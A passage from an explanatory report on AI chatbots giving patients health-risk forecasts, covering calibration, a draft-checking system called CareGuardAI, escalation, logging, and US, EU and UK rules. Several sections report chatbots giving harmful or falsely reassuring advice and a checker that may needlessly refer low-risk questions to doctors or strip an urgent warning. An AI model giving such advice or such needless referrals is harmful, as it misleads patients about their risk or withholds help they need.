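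The 90% is an average over everyone, so it can hide serious failures. If only 5% of people have the event, a program that always answers "no event" is right 95% of the time but misses every event. Similarly, the table above gives "no event" for a patient with an 8% forecast, although 8% would be enough to send Ruth to the hospital. A developer can set a separate cutoff for each outcome so that the guarantee also covers the people who will have the event, but the software will then abstain more often.

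The average can also hide differences between groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives an invented example from skin diagnosis. If 95% of patients are white and the method covers the right answer for 92% of those white patients, it can meet its 90% target while covering only 62% of Black patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in real forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The ranges were wide enough for most patients but too narrow for high-risk groups, such as carriers of the APOE4 gene variant. Correcting the ranges separately for each group worked except in the rarest groups, some of which had fewer than 20 patients to learn from.

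The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the old ones. Suppose the method covers the true outcome for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, the average is 90%. If more sick people start using the chatbot and half the cases are hard, the average falls to 82.5% without any change to the software. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes adjustments for such changes. These adjustments can't help if the model also becomes less accurate within a group.

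*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests a partial remedy on forecasts of death in the hospital. The researchers calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement, because the model's errors may differ between the two groups. Across the combined data from 82 hospitals, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage in the worse group from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for one model, and from 2.9 to 2.6 for another. When the researchers examined each hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three models they tried and disappeared for one, because errors in opposite directions at different hospitals had partly canceled out in the combined data. The results for individual hospitals matter more to a patient, who goes to only one.

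Making coverage more even across groups usually means the software abstains more often. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that several methods improve coverage for particular groups by keeping many more possible outcomes, which makes the answers less informative. When there are only two possible outcomes, keeping both gives the patient no answer.

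### Risk bands instead of percentages

If nobody has checked a model's percentages against outcomes, the software shouldn't show them. It could instead show a risk category such as "low", "moderate" or "high". Vera Zúñiga argues that the category usually matters more to a clinical decision than the exact score.

But an inaccurate forecast can put people in the wrong band. A model that halves every risk, for example, will put many people in too low a band. A band can also be too wide to guide a decision. If "low" means anything under 10%, it covers both 3% and 8%, which lie on opposite sides of Ruth's 4.8% threshold. Developers should therefore set the limits where decisions change and report what happened to earlier users in each band, for example "60 of the last 1,000 people in this band needed hospital care".

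Bands cause no refusals, but they discard information, as the drop in ChatGPT's day 1 AUROC in the Antalya study showed.

### Checking the draft reply

Other software can review the reply before Ruth sees it. In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) built such a system for general medical questions, not forecasts.

In CareGuardAI, a small language model first sorts the question by type of risk and asks about missing facts, such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. It passes instructions such as "do not prescribe" to GPT-4o-mini, which writes a draft. Another small model, Llama 3.1, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 for the harm that could follow if a patient acted on it, and again for false or unsupported claims. CareGuardAI releases the draft only if both ratings are 1 or 2. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini revises it, up to three times. If the draft still fails, the patient gets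 a standard message, such as advice to consult a professional. The process takes about 14 seconds.

The table shows the share of answers with both ratings at 1 or 2.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because success means approval by CareGuardAI's own raters, which passed almost every draft at the first attempt. Either the instructions to GPT-4o-mini worked extremely well, or the raters pass drafts too easily. The rater for false claims was far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.77 on MedHallu. No patient acted on any of the answers, so the benchmarks can't show whether the system prevents harm.

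Both raters could easily approve the forecast "your risk is 4%" when the true figure is 8%, because the sentence doesn't prescribe anything or contradict a textbook. Checking the figure would take outcome data, which neither rater has.

Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that CareGuardAI may needlessly refer people with low-risk questions to a doctor, but they don't report how often. The system blocked at most 1.3% of answers, but that figure excludes released answers that only recommend seeing a professional. Revision can also remove a useful warning. In one example, a person who is always thirsty suspects diabetes. The draft said that diabetes was most likely and told the person to start checking their blood sugar immediately. The approved version said that thirst has several causes and recommended seeing a professional, without urgency. The draft claimed too much, but it would have been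 the better answer for someone developing ketoacidosis.

### Passing the case to a person

If Ruth's blood pressure reading is 96, the software should escalate her case, which requires a person or service to receive it. MedCity News (2025) describes a woman who told ChatGPT several times that she was thinking of suicide. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone but could not alert anyone itself, and she later took her own life.

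The consensus framework by Jayaraman and colleagues recommends safeguards for AI agents to organizations that provide health care. Experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics worked through five example uses of these agents and listed risks from the agent, the data, the patient and the clinician. They recommend clear paths for escalating to a human, ranking alerts by priority, and letting clinicians override the agent. They also recommend mandatory checklists for the agent's conversations and an assessment of whether each patient is suited to using an agent. The framework has not yet been peer reviewed and rests on expert judgement. The experts did not measure whether any of these steps reduces harm.

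A clinic has staff who can receive an alert, but a consumer chatbot usually doesn't. If a popular chatbot passed a million people a week to clinicians for ten minutes each, the calls would take about 167,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 4,200 clinicians. Consumer products will therefore mostly tell patients to call an ambulance or their own doctor, and nobody will know whether they did. The software could at least ask Ruth an hour later whether she has found help. Needless escalation also affects other patients, because it takes up the time of the people who answer the calls.

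### Logs and monitoring

Suppose the software wrongly tells Ruth that her risk is low, and she collapses two days later. The hospital's doctors will see the infection but won't see the forecast. DeVerna and colleagues argue that such harms are "structurally hidden" because only the company can see the conversations. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* reports that their paper has since appeared in *Nature Health*.

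The main example is a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in the hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him. When a drug harms a patient, by contrast, a report goes to a public system, where a pattern can emerge that no single doctor would notice. Patients may not complain about a chatbot either, because someone who wrongly believed a symptom was harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot.

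Companies study their own users' conversations, but outsiders can't check what the companies find or whether they report it. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Kai-Cheng Yang, one of the four researchers, told reporters that literally nobody is monitoring this advice, which overstates the problem. To address it, DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own records, companies to report harmful exchanges as drug makers report side effects, and independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems. They argue from individual cases, so their paper doesn't show how common such harm is.

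A useful forecast log would record the event, the time span, the probability, the facts the software had and lacked, the model version, and any rule that was triggered. Someone must later add whether the event occurred. Suppose 2,000 people receive a forecast of 8% and 200 have the event, when about 160 would be expected. If the forecasts were accurate, the count would usually fall within about 24 of 160 (two standard deviations, each √(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 12), so the forecasts are almost certainly too low. With 50 people, the same error would produce five events instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A fault that affects a small group could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

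Monitoring does not itself cause refusals, but it requires collecting sensitive data, and outcomes are easy to record incorrectly. A correct forecast that leads to successful treatment will look like a false alarm in the log. If the company surveys users to learn their outcomes, it will miss those who died.

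## What do laws and usage rules permit?

Most software safeguards are optional unless a law or a contract requires them. How the law treats a forecast like Ruth's depends heavily on who sees it first and how soon the predicted event might happen.

### Four criteria in US law

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

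1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

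The first two criteria concern the input data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that used Ruth's cholesterol result could therefore qualify, while software that interpreted the waveform of her heart tracing could not.

The fourth criterion is difficult for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing inputs. The maker of a tool based on SCORE2 could supply all this, because the equation and the studies behind it are public. If a chatbot wrote "12%" without using a calculator, a doctor would have no calculation to review, and any explanation the chatbot then gave might not show where the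 number really came from.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

### The same forecast over two time spans

One of the guidance's examples is close to Ruth's ten-year forecast. In it, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart, and a health professional considers the result.

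This software does not fully meet the third criterion because it gives one specific output, and the agency interprets the criterion as covering options for a professional to consider. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency exercises enforcement discretion, which means that the software is still legally a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

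Small changes to the software can remove this leniency:

| Forecast shown to a health professional | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events | Enforcement discretion |
| Cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulatory oversight |
| Future cardiovascular events, using genetic data of unproven relevance | Regulatory oversight |
| Death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion |
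| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, using near real-time measurements to guide immediate action | Regulatory oversight |
| Hospitalization for heart failure, using data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Regulatory oversight |

The guidance sets no general cutoff between 24 hours and several years. Ruth's forecast for her chest pressure covered two days, but she had to decide that evening whether to go to the hospital. The agency would probably treat it like the 24-hour forecast, because the agency is concerned with how urgent the decision is. The heart failure example supports this reading, because it gives no time span and the agency still describes it as supporting time-critical decisions. The agency also considers software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke a device, and intends to oversee it. This seems to include sepsis alerts like Epic's, although the guidance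 names no products.

Stricter rules for urgent forecasts make sense, but a ten-year forecast that is too low can also do serious harm by leading a patient to go without preventive treatment for years.

### When the patient sees it first

In all of those examples, the reader is a health professional. Under the FDA guidance, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device. A calculator that qualifies for enforcement discretion when a doctor uses it would therefore no longer be covered by that example if it sent the same 12% directly to Ruth.

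However, the guidance refers to older policies under which the agency does not enforce device requirements for some patient-facing software, even if it counts as a device. The 2022 version of one of these policies, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, covers symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. It also covers tools that use age, sex and behavioral risk factors to give preventive advice from established authorities. Ruth's ten-year forecast might fit the second description if the chatbot used a recognized calculator and followed a guideline. Her two-day forecast for chest pressure would be much harder to fit under either description.

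US device law also depends on intended use, and OpenAI says that it does not intend its health product for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is not conclusive, because regulators can also consider how a company promotes and designs a product. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, advises developers to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims. But a general chatbot can forecast a heart attack without anyone having designed a feature for that, and the older policies were written for products with narrower purposes.

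The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software does not bind the public or the agency, but the statute behind it is binding. The statute lets the government bring exempt software back under the device rules if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The January revision of the guidance kept many existing policies, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

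### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The page also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would require new legal powers.

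The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information that doesn't direct anyone to do anything, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At the next level, software gives information that directs an action, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts fully autonomously.

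Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some examples from the FDA paper. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, though the software only provides information in both cases. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

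Ruth's 12% over ten years would be near the low end of the first axis, directiveness, and "call an ambulance now" would be higher. "Your risk of a heart attack in the next two days is 8%" is harder to place. It contains no instruction, but 8% is above Ruth's decision threshold of 4.8%, so the number alone is enough to send her to the hospital. The paper allows for such cases by treating directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should".

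A conversation can also move along the axis. Ruth might ask what her cholesterol result means, then what her risk is, and finally whether she can skip her next appointment. The FDA is considering how to assess such conversations as a whole. It is also considering whether patient-facing software carries more risk because patients may be less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For software that escalates cases, escalating too little and escalating too much would both count as safety problems.

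### Does "talk to your doctor" change anything?

Developers often add a notice telling patients to consult a doctor. If that notice made an output less directive, a developer could move a product into a lower risk category by adding one sentence.

Commentators describe the agency's position differently. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, says that the notice does not make an output that directs action less directive. Hall Render says only that it may not. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes the agency as still considering the question. The two more cautious accounts better fit the agency's paper, which sets no policy.

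The small experiment with voice assistants is a good reason to give the notice little weight. Participants chose not to contact a professional in most of the trials that included a disclaimer. Ruth would still read that she can wait until Monday, even if the answer added "but talk to your doctor."

### Testing software like a clinician

The paper also suggests a "competency-based" way to test software that can receive almost any question. Under this approach, which the agency is considering, developers would first run the finished product through benchmarks and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors in a similar way. They test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning and then watch her work with patients, rather than testing her on every case she might meet.

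The benchmarks could cover ten areas, as Innolitics lists them. Several of these match problems that researchers have already found in chatbots:

| Area | What a test might look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Too much reassurance, or too little or too much escalation |
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on an answer too early |
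| Quantitative analysis | Wrong unit conversions, or accepting implausible values |
| Robustness | Different answers to a reworded question |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some ages, dialects or levels of literacy |

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. The least demanding is to run the software on past patients' data. Developers could also record its answers in a live clinic without letting them affect care, test it with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers to real cases, or run a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial. The agency does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

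In this summary, the calibration area covers whether software's answers sound too certain. A tool could pass a test of this and still give inaccurate percentages, so developers would also need to compare its forecasts with outcomes. They could do this with past patients' records if the records are complete enough.

The agency suggests judging many devices against a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", according to the website DHInsights. This standard is sensible for open-ended advice that has no single right answer, but weaker for forecasts, because their accuracy can eventually be checked against outcomes. If clinicians underestimate the risk for most high-risk patients, a model could match them and still falsely reassure many people.

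Perhaps the paper's most consequential question is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to developers, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the software in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also expects the change to save developers money.

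Monitoring catches errors that studies miss, but patients are exposed to those errors until it does. In the earlier monitoring example, 200 people had had the event before it was clear that the forecasts were too low. Relying on monitoring to find errors is easier to justify for a ten-year forecast that a doctor will discuss with Ruth than for one that could lead her to stay at home tonight. Monitoring a ten-year forecast takes longer, though, because most of the outcomes will not be known for years.

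If a device maker builds its software on another company's language model, that company may update the model without the device maker's involvement. The agency asks how device makers should detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. A filing would not authorize the model for any medical use.

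Some products can already get through the existing process. According to Innolitics, the agency cleared UpDoc, a tool that uses a language model, on December 23, 2025. The model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol determines what happens, and clinicians supervise it. UpDoc is much narrower than a chatbot that will forecast anything a patient asks about.

### The comments and what may follow

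The comment period closed on October 19. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), they came from patients, health providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The business federation asks the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful products or discourage investment, and wants patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to the design. Its comments draw on the views of device makers, model developers and health systems, so it represents many of the companies that would have to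 follow the rules.

Some companies want clearer rules. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the agency, companies would face either a patchwork of regulations or a reactionary response to bad actors. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said no one really wants to go first while the rules are uncertain.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health center, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion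 Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach in the new discussion paper would almost certainly require Congress to change the statute.

Even a finished framework might not cover Ruth's chatbot. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. The agency acknowledges that "some or all" of the health uses now spreading may not be the focus of its oversight.

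### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease and has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally at least class IIa, whether a doctor or a patient reads the information, and an independent organization called a notified body must assess the software before sale. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, up to class III for death or irreversible harm. A tool intended to produce Ruth's ten-year forecast could therefore need outside assessment even if only her doctor saw the result, and one intended for her chest pressure could fall into the highest class.

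In Europe, as in the US, much depends on the purpose the developer states in its instructions and advertising. A developer that offers a general chatbot and disclaims medical use can argue that it has not made a medical device, even if European patients ask the chatbot for forecasts every day.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. The law does not require a clinician to approve each forecast before a patient sees it. It also places duties on organizations that use these systems but exempts people who use them for personal purposes, so a patient at home is not a substitute for a trained overseer. These duties were due to apply to medical devices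 in August 2027, but the EU has delayed them. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older EU directives. Their definition of a device covers diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and treatment but does not mention prediction, so a forecasting tool counts as a device only if it serves one of the other purposes. Much stand-alone software has fallen into class I, the lowest class, whose makers can generally declare their own compliance. The same forecasting tool could therefore need an independent assessment in France but not in England. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned to put more software into higher classes and has tested AI products with their makers in its AI Airlock program.

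### State rules on AI and patients

US states regulate the practice of medicine, and some have passed laws on what AI may tell patients. These laws mostly concern disclosure and false impressions, not the accuracy of forecasts.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. If Ruth's clinic sent her the 12% forecast automatically, it would have to include the notice, but it would not if a doctor had read and approved the message first, even in ten seconds. AB 3030 does not cover a chatbot that Ruth uses on her own.

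Another California law, AB 489, does apply to chatbot developers. Since January 2026, it has prohibited AI products from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. State licensing boards enforce it. A developer could break this law if its chatbot called itself "Dr. Heart", but would not break it if the chatbot gave Ruth an inaccurate 12% risk estimate under its own name.

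Illinois adopted a stricter law in 2025, but only for mental health. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic communication with clients, and violations carry fines of up to $10,000. A suicide risk forecast given to a client as part of therapy could fall under this law, but a heart disease forecast would not.

### The unlicensed-advice lawsuit

A September 2026 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave medical advice without a license. The allegation concerns the advice itself rather than false impressions, which AB 489 addresses, so it could matter even for a chatbot that always makes clear that it is software.

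A chatbot's medical advice could arguably count as unlicensed practice, because a person who assessed a stranger's symptoms and recommended treatment would normally need a license, and a patient can suffer the same harm if a program does it. A developer could argue in response that licensing laws were written for people, and that its chatbot is like a medical reference book, which gives information without treating anyone. That comparison is weaker when the chatbot has read the patient's own records and answers a question about her.

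A forecast alone would be a harder case than a diagnosis or a prescription. Public websites have offered heart-risk calculators for years, and Ruth could use one to get a percentage from her own values without a clinician. Telling her "Your risk is 12%, so you don't need a statin" is much closer to what a doctor does. An allegation does not establish the law, and a trial court's ruling would not bind courts in other states.

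### What the developers' own rules require

AI companies also set rules for the people who use their models. These policies change often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 29, 2025, prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Some news outlets and social media users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the terms were not new and the model's behavior had not changed. OpenAI announced a dedicated health product within three months.

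The policy doesn't define "appropriate involvement". A startup that used OpenAI's model to send patients personal forecasts with no clinician involved would probably break the rule. It is less clear how the rule applies when Ruth asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, about her cholesterol.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 15, 2025, classes medical guidance as a high-risk use when the output goes to consumers. A qualified professional must review the content before it goes out, and the business must disclose that it used AI. General wellness advice, for example on sleep or exercise, is exempt. If a company built a heart-risk app on Claude, the policy would require a professional to review Ruth's 12% forecast before she saw it. The policy comes closer than any of the laws described above to requiring expert oversight of each forecast.

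Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated healthcare decisions that materially harm a person's rights if made without human supervision. A forecast that Ruth reads and acts on herself would probably not count as an automated decision. Google's terms for developers who connect to its Gemini models have been stricter, barring use in clinical practice or to provide medical advice.

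All of these are contract terms. The company can warn a customer or restrict or close an account, but only if it notices the violation, and outsiders can rarely tell how often it does. A patient harmed by someone else's app usually can't enforce the policy, though she may have other legal claims. The rules also have little force over models that run on someone else's computers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained to forecast hospital events, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and does not exclude medicine. OpenAI has no account to close if a developer puts that model into a patient app.

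### Research data and researchers' warnings

Many forecasting studies use MIMIC, a collection of hospital records from Boston. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes it, requires researchers to complete training in research ethics and sign a data use agreement, in which they promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research, not to share access, and not to try to identify patients. PhysioNet has warned that sending the records to an outside chatbot service can break the ban on sharing unless the service meets PhysioNet's conditions for handling the data.

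PhysioNet's data use agreement binds the researchers who sign it, and PhysioNet can withdraw their access if they break it. Its effect on a finished model is less certain. Because a model may reproduce parts of its training text, PhysioNet advises researchers to treat models trained on the data as sensitive and to share them only under the same agreement. A company that put such a model into a consumer app would go against that advice and might breach the agreement. The terms are meant to protect the patients in the records, and they set no accuracy standard for forecasts given to the app's users.

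Researchers often state their own limits on use. Jacobucci and colleagues asked for a clinician to review their suicide-risk rankings, and Devanand and colleagues advised against most use of language models for prognosis in intensive care.

These statements are not binding unless a license or contract includes them or a regulator adopts them. A developer could read the paper by Jacobucci and colleagues, build a similar model from its own data and show the results directly to users without breaching any agreement with the researchers. But if a user were harmed and sued, her lawyers could cite the paper's warning as evidence that the developer should have known about the risk.

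## What evidence would justify removing the clinician?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the developers' usage policies set a level of accuracy at which patients could receive forecasts without review. Doctors, regulators and companies disagree about what that level should be, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare the software with.

### Three positions

Some doctors want a clinician to see every forecast that could lead to serious harm. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in detail against triage without a clinician. They argue that developers train models to continue a text in the most probable way, while safety depends on catching improbable but deadly diagnoses. They add that one missed catastrophe outweighs many false alarms, and that the patient may not have mentioned the deciding fact. They cite a test with 1,000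 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers gave models less and less of the patient's history. With the full history, the models recognized in 5.2% of cases that they couldn't yet decide. With a fifth of it, that figure rose to only 13.8%. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for a company, Atman Labs.

A clinician can phone Ruth and ask about her arm, so this case doesn't depend on clinicians' ability to spot errors on a screen, which is often poor.

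Others would relax oversight step by step as evidence accumulates. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, outlines one version based on how doctors qualify, starting under supervision and earning their independence. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards. Permanent review would take up doctors' time however good the software became, and once the software's error rate was low enough, reviewers could add more errors than they removed.

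A third group argues that patients are entitled to forecasts now. Robert Wachter, a San Francisco doctor, points out that care is hard to afford and hard to get, and he considers chatbot advice much better than nothing. He told KIOS that it also beats "what you would get from your second cousin". Someone who can't see a doctor for a month still has to decide tonight whether her symptoms can wait, and without a forecast she has to guess. She will also live with the result, and she is already free to look up her symptoms in a book.

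Wachter himself doesn't go that far, since he says AI can't replace a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospitalist who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, advises against using it to triage emergencies but recommends it before or after an appointment. Ruth's ten-year forecast fits his advice, but her forecast for chest pressure doesn't, because chest pressure may be an emergency.

### Compared with what, and at whose risk?

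In an invented example, 10,000 people have a fever and a cough, and 100 of them will become dangerously ill without treatment. Doctors would miss 10 of the 100, a chatbot would miss 20, and people judging for themselves would miss 40.

| What all 10,000 would otherwise have done | Missed without the chatbot | Missed with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 10 | 20 | 10 more |
| Decided alone | 40 | 20 | 20 fewer |

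People who want a clinician to see every forecast have the top row in mind, and Wachter has the bottom row in mind. Real users are a mixture. If a share *f* of them would have seen a doctor, the change in missed cases is

10*f* − 20(1 − *f*) = 30*f* − 20

This is negative when *f* is below two-thirds, so in this example the chatbot does more good than harm if fewer than two-thirds of its users are giving up a doctor's visit. The surveys of chatbot users described earlier don't measure that share. The bottom row may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people without a doctor can still search the web. In the Oxford trial, people who searched the web chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot.

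The benefits and harms also fall on different people. If *f* is one-half, the chatbot causes 5 additional missed cases among the 5,000 people who would have seen a doctor and prevents 10 among the other 5,000. That is 5 fewer missed cases overall, but the first group would have been safer with their doctors. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, warn that selling health models directly to consumers can shift risk onto users. If everyone in the US used these models, about 80 million users there would have limited health literacy. Liu and Liu propose certification that becomes stricter as the risk rises.

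Ruth can knowingly accept a risk only if someone has measured it and told her what it is. This holds even if supporters of immediate access are right that adults may accept risks for themselves.

### Consumer genetic tests

Companies sent people health forecasts without a doctor long before chatbots could write them. 23andMe, a California company, sold a saliva kit with reports on 254 diseases and conditions. In November 2013, the FDA told the company to stop marketing the service until it had authorization. In its letter, the agency warned that a false positive for the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, while a false negative could hide a real risk. The agency also feared that customers would change or stop their medication because of reports on how they respond to drugs.

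The FDA relaxed its oversight of 23andMe's genetic tests in steps. The company had stopped giving health reports to new customers and later returned with narrower ones. The FDA authorized its test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, in 2015. It then authorized risk reports on ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's, in 2017, and a report on three BRCA variants in 2018. 23andMe had to show that its tests read DNA correctly and that ordinary people understood the reports, but not that customers ended up healthier. The agency also decided that once it had reviewed a company's first genetic risk test, the company could add similar ones without a new review.

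The BRCA report can still give false reassurance. The three variants it tests for occur mainly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and researchers know of more than 1,000 others. A woman from another background could receive a clean report and still carry a dangerous variant.

People told their Alzheimer's risk in trials were less distressed than many doctors had feared. In the REVEAL trial, published in 2009, researchers tested the APOE gene in 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's, and told a randomly chosen group their results. Over the following year, this group was not significantly more anxious or depressed than the others. Among those told, carriers of the high-risk variant, APOE4, were more distressed about the test than non-carriers.

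This is good evidence that a forecast of a frightening disease need not cause lasting distress. But genetic counselors explained the results, and the researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, so the trial didn't test disclosure without expert oversight. Distress is only one possible harm. Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues reported in 2014 that older APOE4 carriers who knew their status did worse on a memory test than carriers who didn't. They had not randomly assigned people to the two groups, so other differences might explain the result.

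A gene test is much easier to approve than a chatbot. The same saliva should give the same result every time, and the FDA can read the report before anyone buys the kit. A chatbot can forecast any event a patient asks about, in words that nobody has tested, and its answer may change when she rewords the question or the developer updates the model. A person who receives an Alzheimer's report also has years to see a counselor, whereas Ruth had one evening to act on the forecast about her chest pressure.

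### Immediate release of test results

Since April 2021, US rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have generally required health providers to release test results to patients without delay. Many patients now see a result before their doctor does, as Ruth did with her cholesterol.

In a survey published in 2023, Steitz, Turer and colleagues asked 8,139 patients and carers at four academic medical centers about seeing test results before hearing from a clinician. About 96% wanted results immediately, and the figure was almost as high among people whose results were abnormal. Only 7.5% said that seeing the result first had made them more worried, though this was more common after an abnormal result (16.5%) than after a normal one (5.0%).

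Patients' preference for seeing results immediately is so strong that withholding them until a doctor can review them needs a good justification. Still, fewer than one in five of the people invited answered, all of them had already used the online portal, and a preference for speed doesn't show that it improved anyone's health. Immediate release also shifted some work to clinicians. After it began at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the number of messages patients sent soon after viewing a result roughly doubled.

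A laboratory measured Ruth's cholesterol using controlled methods, and the doctor who ordered the test will eventually see the result and can correct a misunderstanding. But no one ordered the chatbot's 12% forecast, and her doctor may never learn that she received it. The survey therefore supports letting patients see their own data early, but it doesn't show whether they would benefit from an unchecked interpretation of those data.

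### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the New York startup Doctronic would renew prescriptions. Each renewal relies on an implicit forecast that the patient won't come to serious harm from up to 90 more days on the same drug.

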